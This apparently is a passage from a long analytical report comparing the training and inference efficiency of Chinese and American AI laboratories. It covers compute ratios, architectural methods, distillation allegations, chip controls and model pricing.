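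Azhar and Petrovic estimate that the United States had about three times as much deployed AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. By their estimates, China's total at the end of 2025 was about equal to the American total two years earlier. They assume that half of Chinese compute goes to inference, whereas in 2023 most American compute went to training. On that basis, Chinese laboratories had as much compute for training as American laboratories had in mid-2023. If efficiency were constant, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. However, CAISI had measured a gap of eight months, and DeepSeek claimed three to six. Azhar and Petrovic conclude that Chinese laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

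The lag formula, M = R / G^t, reproduces Azhar and Petrovic's range almost exactly, though the calculation here is not theirs. If American compute grows 8-fold in two years, it grows about 2.8-fold a year and doubles in eight months. The training gap of two and a half years is then a factor of about 13. If methods do not improve, M is 8/2 = 4 for total compute and 13/2, or nearly 7, for training alone.

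But dividing by eight months of compute growth alone compares Chinese developers with the American methods of eight months earlier. Methods improved in that time, so a comparison with current American methods also has to divide by eight months of shared progress in methods. If that progress is threefold a year, it amounts to a factor of 2.1 over eight months, and the Chinese advantage falls to between 1.9 and 3.2. The table shows results for other rates of progress and for a lag of five months, close to what scaling01 measured for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

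| Yearly gain from methods | 8-month lag, compute ratio 8 | 8-month lag, compute ratio 13 | 5-month lag, compute ratio 8 | 5-month lag, compute ratio 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 3 times | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 6 times | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 times | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

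For rates of 3 to 10 times a year, the factor is between 0.9 and 5.5. A twofold or threefold advantage is near the middle of that range, but equal efficiency is also possible.

The compute ratio of 13 is probably too high because it excludes inference only from the Chinese total, and American companies now run models for many customers too. If they also use half of their compute for inference, the ratio returns to 8. The claim that Chinese companies use half of theirs is only an assumption. Azhar and Petrovic support it with an estimate that China processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, or some 300 trillion a day. The Chinese editors noted that the official figure for March was just over 140 trillion a day.

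National totals are also a poor guide to individual laboratories, and this problem affects the estimate in the opposite direction. Azhar and Petrovic point out that China divides its compute among many more developers. Pilz and Khan put the ratio for leading developers at about 10 to 1. Combining that ratio with an eight-month lag and threefold progress gives a factor of 2.4.

Growth of 2.8 times a year fits the estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The training compute of individual frontier models has grown faster, about fivefold a year. If fivefold is the right rate for the leader, threefold progress and an eight-month lag give a factor of only 1.3 to 2.2.

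If the essay is right that the compute ratio rose from 3 to 8 while the lag stayed about the same, Chinese efficiency relative to American efficiency must have risen 2.7-fold since 2023. Epoch AI's January 2025 data support some widening of the compute gap, showing training compute growing 2.9-fold a year for leading Chinese models and 4.8-fold for others. In April 2026, however, Epoch AI guessed that the gap in total compute had not changed much, and that this was why the gap in capability had not changed much either. If so, relative efficiency has been roughly constant.

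### Gains that depend on scale

Nearly all of these estimates assume that a factor measured at one amount of compute also holds at another. The regression casts doubt on this, since a laboratory very good at small models may have no advantage with large ones. Among models with below-median compute, Microsoft is about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but above the median it is only 1.3 times as efficient. The Chinese developer 01.AI goes from 11 times DeepSeek's efficiency to about 0.6 times. The error in V3's compute affects the above-median comparisons, but correcting it would raise DeepSeek's efficiency further and make the reversal larger.

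Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest one cause. Most of the improvements they tested were worth less than a factor of 2, but the gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers was larger and grew with compute. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, this gain was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so it grew about 2.6 times larger with each tenfold increase in compute. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text also helped more at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the compute levels of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since LSTMs, with these two changes making up 88 percent of it on a log scale.

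Developers in both countries use Transformers and balance their models in this way, so neither change gives one side an advantage in methods today, but the next change of this type could. If a new method's value grew as quickly with scale, a laboratory with ten times the compute would gain 2.6 times as much from it, even if both adopted it on the same day. The follower's factor would drop from 1 to below 0.4 even if its engineers worked just as well as before. A method that helps small training runs more than large ones could have the opposite effect.

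Small developers may also find such methods harder to discover. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A laboratory that has only enough compute for small experiments could miss a method that shows little benefit at that scale.

The experiments also show that multiplying the gains from separate techniques can overstate their combined effect. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured multiply to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of the changes had a factor of only 7.9. Chinese laboratories publish many techniques with large individual gains, and multiplying those gains would overstate the laboratories' efficiency in the same way.

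The experiments on scale dependence used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to 10²³. DeepSeek V3 used more than a million times as much compute as the largest experiment. The results are good evidence that an efficiency factor can change with scale, but they aren't enough to estimate how much a Chinese laboratory's factor would change if it got ten times as many chips.

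### The reasoning models of 2026

No estimate of training efficiency for the leading models of 2026 is as direct as the comparison of V3 and GPT-4.5. As of late November 2026, the latest general estimate of progress in methods in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* was the tenfold guess from February. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because the study's data don't cover the compute models use while reasoning. When they included them, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

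Reasoning complicates the definition of efficiency as well as the data, because a model can score higher by working on each question for longer, which uses more inference compute but no more training compute. If a Chinese model needs more reasoning to match an American one, a factor based only on training compute overstates its efficiency. This may be true of Kimi K3, which scaling01 judges to be generally less efficient at reasoning than the American models.

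K3 also revived the argument about whether efficiency can replace compute. About a week before its release, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, cited the line and questioned the assumption that computing power determines capability. Early assessments put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those assessments are consistent with SemiAnalysis's claim, since they place K3 short of the frontier. They are also consistent with a high compute factor, since Moonshot got close with what was probably much less compute.

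The size of that factor depends mostly on numbers that American companies haven't published. Unemployment Labs' best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for K3's final run implies on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP. There is no comparable figure for GPT-5.4 Pro, the first public US model to reach K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Parameter counts are a poor substitute, because training compute depends on how many parameters a model uses for each token and how much text it learns from, and neither is public for the American models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice the roughly 1.5 trillion that scaling01 estimates for Opus 4.8, a model with roughly equal capability, and close to the 3 trillion or so it estimates for GPT-5.6.

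## Where efficiency comes from and whether it can be kept

Efficiency narrows a compute gap only if it helps the side with less compute more than the side with more. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI applied this test to three options for a laboratory with little compute: inventing better methods than its rivals, copying their methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Only invention could put the laboratory ahead, because the other two depend on what rivals have already developed.

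Epoch AI concluded that invention may favor the laboratories with more compute and that copying helps both sides. But training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps the follower, and Epoch AI guesses that the savings are several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

DeepSeek's V3 is a good test of the claim about invention because DeepSeek published the model's design. Its main methods include mixture-of-experts layers, latent attention and low-precision arithmetic.

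### Mixture-of-experts models

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all of the feed-forward parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. V3's router scores 256 experts for each token and sends it to the eight that score highest. One more expert processes every token. The layer combines the experts' results and passes them to the next layer, which has its own router.

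This is how V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts the model's training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3's pre-training took roughly a tenth as many FLOP as Llama's.

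Mixture-of-experts probably accounts for only part of that saving, since V3 also had other improvements. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* collects more controlled comparisons, which give smaller factors. An earlier DeepSeek model of this type matched Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute, a factor of 2.5. Google's Switch Transformer trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model with the same compute per token.

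The method saves arithmetic but needs more memory and more communication. All 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, even though each token uses few of them. At one byte each, they need at least nine H800 chips. The experts are on different chips, which must constantly send tokens to each other, and Nvidia had slowed this kind of data exchange in the H800.

This method isn't exclusive to Chinese developers. Google researchers did much of the early work on it for language models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models use it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also argues that its largest benefits come in training runs above 10²³ FLOP, which would favor bigger developers, but the evidence for this is thin. In the paper's experiments with small models, methods of this type did worse than the baseline at the smaller size and about as well at the larger one. The disadvantage therefore disappeared with scale,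 but the experiments didn't reach the scale where the advantage should appear. Leading laboratories in both countries train models with well over 10²³ FLOP anyway.

### Latent attention

To produce a new token, a Transformer compares it with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the model needs two lists of numbers per attention head: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The chip stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip must reread it for every new token, so reading from memory, rather than arithmetic, limits the speed.

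Earlier fixes let several attention heads share keys and values, which makes models somewhat worse, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead compresses the keys and values of all heads into one much shorter list and stores only that. The model learns the compression during training.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a reduction in the key-value cache of up to 93.3 percent, but the saving depends on which model V3 is compared with. Zhao and colleagues give 70 kilobytes per token for V3, 327 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 therefore needs 79 percent less than Qwen and 86 percent less than Llama, both of which already share keys and values between heads. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up 7 gigabytes and Llama's 52, on chips with 80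 gigabytes of memory.

Latent attention saves memory when a model generates text, so it does little to reduce the FLOP needed for pre-training. It helps more with R&D compute used for inference, as in reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation.

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024 with its V2 model. Azhar and Petrovic, in the essay that Huxiu published in translation, write that it had spread to Moonshot's Kimi K2, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling-2.5 within about a year. The spread took somewhat longer, since Kimi K2 came out 14 months after V2 and GLM-5 only in early 2026. American developers can read the same papers and could use the method in their closed models, but whether they do is unknown.

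### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers have usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and which Nvidia's Hopper chips can process twice as fast. Rounding errors are larger with 8-bit numbers, because 8 bits can represent at most 256 values. DeepSeek therefore used higher precision for the parts of the calculation that are more sensitive to these errors.

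Low precision lets a developer do more training per hour of chip time, but it doesn't change the number of operations, so it has no effect on a compute factor measured in FLOP. For V3, even the time saved may have been modest. Its chips averaged a speed that is normal for 16-bit training, so the faster arithmetic may have done little more than offset the slow connections between them.

DeepSeek has since gone further with V4 Flash, which mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. But this source of efficiency depends on hardware. Nvidia's newest chips gain the most speed on short numbers, and American developers have far more of those chips. If both sides move to shorter numbers, the gap in usable compute will probably grow.

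### How much compute an invention takes

None of these three methods gives Chinese developers a lasting advantage. They could still stay ahead if they kept inventing new methods faster than American developers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute that would take. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

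Most of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop by today's standards. The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, roughly 80,000 times less than V3's training. Nine innovations took almost no FLOP because they are faster ways of doing a mathematically identical calculation, though testing some of them required many chips. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could have developed about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods in rival countries.

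However, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, nearly a third of the compute used in V3's final run. The median hardware would then be around 1,000 H100s. A leading Chinese developer already has hundreds of times that, going by Pilz and Khan's average, but a university group does not.

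Barnett's count also leaves out failed experiments, as the paper acknowledges, and later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. These omissions matter a lot because Denain and Wu's figures imply that 77 to 90 percent of R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai went to something other than final runs. A laboratory with ten times the compute won't necessarily have better ideas, but it can test ten times as many, or test them at a larger scale. Barnett's results are therefore good evidence that scarce chips don't prevent invention, but much weaker evidence about which side will invent more.

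Epoch AI sees arguments both for and against the idea that scarce compute encourages new methods. A laboratory short of compute has more reason to try an unusual method, and a failure wastes more compute when the training run is larger. But OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. They can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

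### Copying in both directions

Other developers can copy an advance quickly. Epoch AI mentions that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Part of the reason may be that rivals learn from a release that something is possible, so they know their own efforts are likely to succeed.

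Even a perfect copy comes late, because the follower still has to train a new model. Epoch AI assumes this training takes three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Copying also has not freed Chinese laboratories from running their own experiments, as the R&D spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows.

Publication probably helps American developers more than Chinese ones at present. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish papers and model weights, so American engineers can study their methods in detail. The leading American laboratories disclose little about their best models, and Chinese engineers have to infer much of what they do. Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge in both directions, but according to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

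Within China, methods spread easily. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes companies hiring away one another's researchers in an industry where everyone works within a two-hour flight of each other. Azhar and Petrovic found the same openness on their visits, with ByteDance as the main exception. This sharing raises the efficiency of the average Chinese laboratory, but it doesn't help China keep a method from the United States, because the papers and weights are available to everyone.

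### What distillation saves

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described distillation in testimony to the US Senate as prompting one model for outputs to use as training data for another. In a stricter version, a new "student" model learns from the probabilities that an older "teacher" model gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model, but closed models usually provide only text.

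DeepSeek supplied a useful test in January 2025, when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1. Epoch AI gives the scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA's science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
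| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but loses nearly two thirds of it on the harder AIME. On GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, it scores not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a generally capable model.

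The student models had also taken a lot of compute to pre-train. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter model took around 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as V3. Distillation gave it reasoning skills that R1 had acquired through reinforcement learning, but didn't replace pre-training.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for its broader estimate of a several-fold saving is weak. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's small models seem to do nearly as well as the large ones they come from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. But such small models often do worse on factual knowledge, and distilled models may fit particular benchmarks unusually well.

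Distillation requires little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, or 0.03 percent of the text V3 was trained on. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Distillation meets Epoch AI's test better than any other source of efficiency, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. It is also the easiest source to lose, because there is nothing new to distill if American laboratories restrict their best models to internal use or selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Laboratories that distill also still need their own reinforcement learning to build reasoning skills across many kinds of tasks.

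### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. In June, it accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the state-run Global Times.

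The US government made similar accusations in July, when President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology and US officials said it had distilled models including Claude Fable 5. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and Kimi K3 had launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that several AI experts criticized the lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

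Xian's argument is strong against the idea that Fable 5 shaped K3's pre-training, which must have taken much longer than two weeks. It is weaker for post-training, the last stage of training. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, which its cluster could complete in about two and a half hours. K3's post-training was probably much larger, but two weeks could still be enough to add some distilled data.

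In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says that distillation is the core of the development strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, "not merely a supplement". It also repeats the claim about Fable 5 and K3, and calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

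The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may mean later updates of V3 and R1. The later American models can't have contributed to the original V3, which is the version the $5.6 million cost figure covers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have, but the agencies don't say how much of their output DeepSeek used.

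On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Most of the replies have come from the Chinese government. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models too (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Even if both sides distill, the benefit is unequal, because a laboratory learns less from a model weaker than its own.

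Chinese laboratories have probably distilled American models to some extent, since the practice is cheap and common and many companies have reported it. None of the published allegations establishes how much of the laboratories' performance comes from distillation.

### Counting the teacher's compute

A distilled model benefits from compute that another company paid for, so counting only its own training FLOP makes its developer look more efficient than it would be without that help. Kratsios similarly argued in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

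It is less obvious how to correct for distillation. Suppose a student takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that without distillation both its developer and a reference developer would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same score. Suppose also that the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 100 billion parameters for each of the 100 billion tokens the student learns from.

| What the count includes | Student's compute (FLOP) | Compute factor |
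| --- | --- | --- |
| The student's own training | 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
| Its training and the generation of the teacher's outputs | 1.002 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
| Its training and all of the teacher's training | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.27 |
| What it would have needed without the teacher | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |

Including the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs barely changes the total. Including all of the teacher's training overstates the total, because the rival would have trained that model for its customers anyway. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that whether distillation is efficient also depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. In experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, distillation beat ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, if the teacher already existed or had other uses. If a developer had to train a teacher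 for just one student, training the student directly worked better.

The measured factor of 3 is the right one for predicting what Chinese laboratories will build while they can still learn from American models, but the last row would be better if that access ended or if they had to move past the American frontier. If distillation cuts the compute they need by a factor of 3 for all of them, removing it lowers the range for leading Chinese laboratories from 1–5 to 0.3–1.7. With effective compute at the frontier growing 15-fold a year, losing a factor of 3 would add about five months to the lag.

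In-house distillation causes a smaller version of this problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes distilling V3 from DeepSeek's own R1, and American laboratories distill their own large models into small ones. The FLOP count for the final run also omits the teacher's compute in these cases. A full count of the company's R&D compute includes it, unless the teacher belongs to a rival.

### Did the chip controls cause the efficiency?

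Many observers think the controls made Chinese laboratories efficient. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that Chinese laboratories found forms of attention that need less compute because they had less of it, while American laboratories at first just used more compute on an inefficient technique (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money.

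*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect in research papers. It counts Chinese and American authors' contributions on six efficiency topics from 2022 to 2025, and tracks how the difference changed after the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. China gained on the United States in areas including model compression, efficient inference, cheaper fine-tuning and running models on small devices.

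This fits the claim but is weak evidence for it. The study compares numbers of contributions rather than shares of all research, and China's output of AI papers was growing quickly on every topic. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 efficiency contributions out of 10,000, and China's total then grows by half. China then leads by 500 efficiency contributions, even though both countries still devote a tenth of their work to efficiency. The data also include only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether the trend had already begun. Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association rather than a causal effect.

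They also found that developers in China made 0.143 extra copies of open-source AI software per project per week around four US policy events, compared with 0.012 for American developers. But they inferred each developer's country from the time of day, so they probably counted many Europeans and Indians as Chinese, and copying software isn't the same as making models more efficient.

Cost and competition are the main rival explanation. Lin describes price wars that destroyed profit margins across the Chinese industry, starting when ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024. A company in that position has to make its models cheaper to run no matter how many chips it can buy. Chinese AI startups also raised much less money than American ones, $12.4 billion compared with $285 billion in 2025, by Azhar and Petrovic's figures. DeepSeek's chief executive may be right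 about DeepSeek, which a hedge fund financed, but most of its competitors would have been short of compute even without the controls.

Developers that faced no controls made similar choices. The French company Mistral released an open-weight mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, five months before DeepSeek's V2. OpenAI, with far more chips than any Chinese laboratory, used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

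The controls have most clearly affected the details of Chinese designs. Zhao and colleagues write that they fitted each design decision to the limits of their hardware. V3's training system overlaps calculation with communication, so the chips keep working while data moves between them. This helps on any cluster, but it helps more on H800s because their connections are slower. Such savings recover part of the performance lost to the controls, and they would give a laboratory with unrestricted chips a smaller gain.

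The controls probably pushed Chinese laboratories to work harder on efficiency and to choose methods that suit weaker chips, but that doesn't mean the controls left them better off. A laboratory that loses half of its compute has to double its efficiency to get the same results as before, and to catch up it needs further gains that its rivals don't adopt.

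## Capability per unit of compute when models are run

A developer trains a model once but needs compute for inference every time someone uses it. Efficiency in training is a weak guide to efficiency in use, partly because developers can trade one for the other.

Suppose two models score the same on a test. Model A has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Model B has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25 percent more. But running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so B needs half as much inference compute as A. After processing about 15 trillion tokens, B has made up for its extra training compute. By the official count for March 2026, China's models together process that many tokens in under three hours. The developer of a popular model therefore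 has good reason to choose B, even though its training looks less efficient.

Reasoning is the opposite trade, since it raises a model's score through more inference compute instead of more training.

### From tokens to tasks

For someone who wants work done, the relevant quantity is the cost of a finished task:

cost per task = tokens used × compute per token × cost of compute.

Developers usually charge by the token. A token price combines the last two terms with the seller's profit and leaves out the first, so the model with the lower token price can still be the more expensive one to use. Here is a made-up example with two models, C and D, that do the same task equally well:

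| | Model C | Model D | Model C on cheaper compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per token | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP | $5.00 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per task | 0.6 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

C costs 40 percent less per token than D but 50 percent more per task, because it writes two and a half times as many tokens. In the last column, cheap chips or electricity make C cheaper per task, although it still uses 50 percent more compute.

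Models with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's first Muse Spark model used about 59 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and scored 52, while Claude Opus 4.6 used about 158 million and scored 53. Token use also changes between versions of the same model. According to *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing* (Kharisma, 2026), Meta kept its token prices the same for Muse Spark 1.2, but the cost per task rose from $0.29 to $0.40. The new version also scored three points higher.

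Agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* estimates that an agent may take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task. At each turn, the model needs everything that has happened so far as input. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by keeping the KV cache from earlier turns, and they charge much less for this cached input.

### The price gap

Azhar and Petrovic compared model prices in a May 2026 essay in Huxiu. DeepSeek charged $0.43 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 11 times as much for input and 28 times as much for output.

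V4 Pro's output price was still $0.87 in July, but other Chinese models cost much more. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) lists output prices of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $15 for Kimi K3, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. Early assessments rated K3 about level with Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $25 according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The US model therefore cost only 1.7 times as much per output token as a Chinese model of roughly equal capability.

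In September the research firm Rhodium compared models by cost per task, as Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports. A standard task cost $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models, even after a round of price increases, and $2 to $4 on the most expensive Claude models, which is 4 to 100 times as much. Part of this gap reflects the greater capability of the top Claude models.

DeepSeek's price advantage over Opus 4.6 quadrupled with no change to V4 Pro itself, which shows how loosely price and compute are connected. When CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, it used prices of $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, four times those in Azhar and Petrovic's comparison. The blog survival8 (2026) attributes the difference to a 75 percent price cut that DeepSeek later made permanent. At the old prices, Opus 4.6 cost only about three times as much as V4 Pro for input and seven times as much for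 output.

### What else goes into a price

Meta sells Muse Spark 1.3 at two prices. A million output tokens cost $4.25 on the standard plan and $0.20 on the "contributor" plan, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*. *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* explains that customers get the discount by letting Meta train on their data. The compute per token is presumably the same on both plans, but the prices differ 21-fold, nearly as much as those of V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

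Profit margins also differ widely. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of providing a service, which for an AI model are mostly chips and electricity. If two companies each spend $1 to generate a million tokens, the one with a 20 percent gross margin charges $1.25 and the one with a 70 percent gross margin charges $3.33.

Azhar and Petrovic cite margins of 50 percent for Z.ai and 70 percent for MiniMax as a sign that low Chinese prices are sustainable. Later figures are less uniform. Most of the figures below come from an Epoch AI report on Chinese AI revenue, which Zhang Yaqi summarizes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* An API is the service through which programmers pay to use a model.

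| Company | Business | Period | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | API | 2025 | 18.9% |
| Z.ai | API | First half of 2026 | 24.6% |
| Z.ai | Models installed on customers' own systems | 2025 | 48.8% |
| MiniMax | API and business services | First nine months of 2025 | 69.4% |
| MiniMax | Consumer apps | First nine months of 2025 | 4.7% |
| MiniMax | Whole company | First half of 2026 | 17.9% |
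| DeepSeek | API for the V4 models | 2026 | 70 to 80% (estimate) |

The 50 percent figure for Z.ai is close to its margin on private installations, which brought in almost three quarters of its 2025 revenue. Its API, whose prices people compare with Claude's, earned less than half that margin. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese providers in general earn API margins of 20 to 40 percent, according to *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Penghui Li, 2026).

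All of these margins are positive, so the companies charge more than it costs to run the models, but not enough to pay for developing them. MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on R&D in the first half of 2026, and investors covered the difference. In that sense investors subsidize the prices, as they do at many American AI companies.

DeepSeek's estimated margin is the best evidence that some Chinese models really are cheap to run. If that margin applies to the $0.87 price, a million output tokens cost DeepSeek roughly $0.17 to $0.26. Anthropic charges about $25 for the same amount from Opus 4.6 and would need a margin of about 99 percent for its costs to be that low. A large part of the price gap must therefore come from a difference in costs. But Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, so the cost difference doesn't establish that DeepSeek needs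 less compute for the same quality of work.

The cost of compute varies too. Electricity is cheaper in China than in much of the United States. Chinese providers may also use more of their chips' capacity. UBS estimates that the leading ones use more than 70 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent across the industry. A chip costs almost as much idle as it does working, so raising use from 45 to 70 percent cuts the chip cost of each token by about a third. This efficiency gain is important for a company that can't buy more chips, but it doesn't change the FLOP per token. A provider whose chips are idle for lack of customers can also cut its prices almost to the cost of electricity for a while, which makes its model look more efficient than it is.

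### Comparisons at equal performance

CAISI has twice compared DeepSeek's costs with those of American models of similar ability, with opposite results. In September 2025, one of the American models it tested cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

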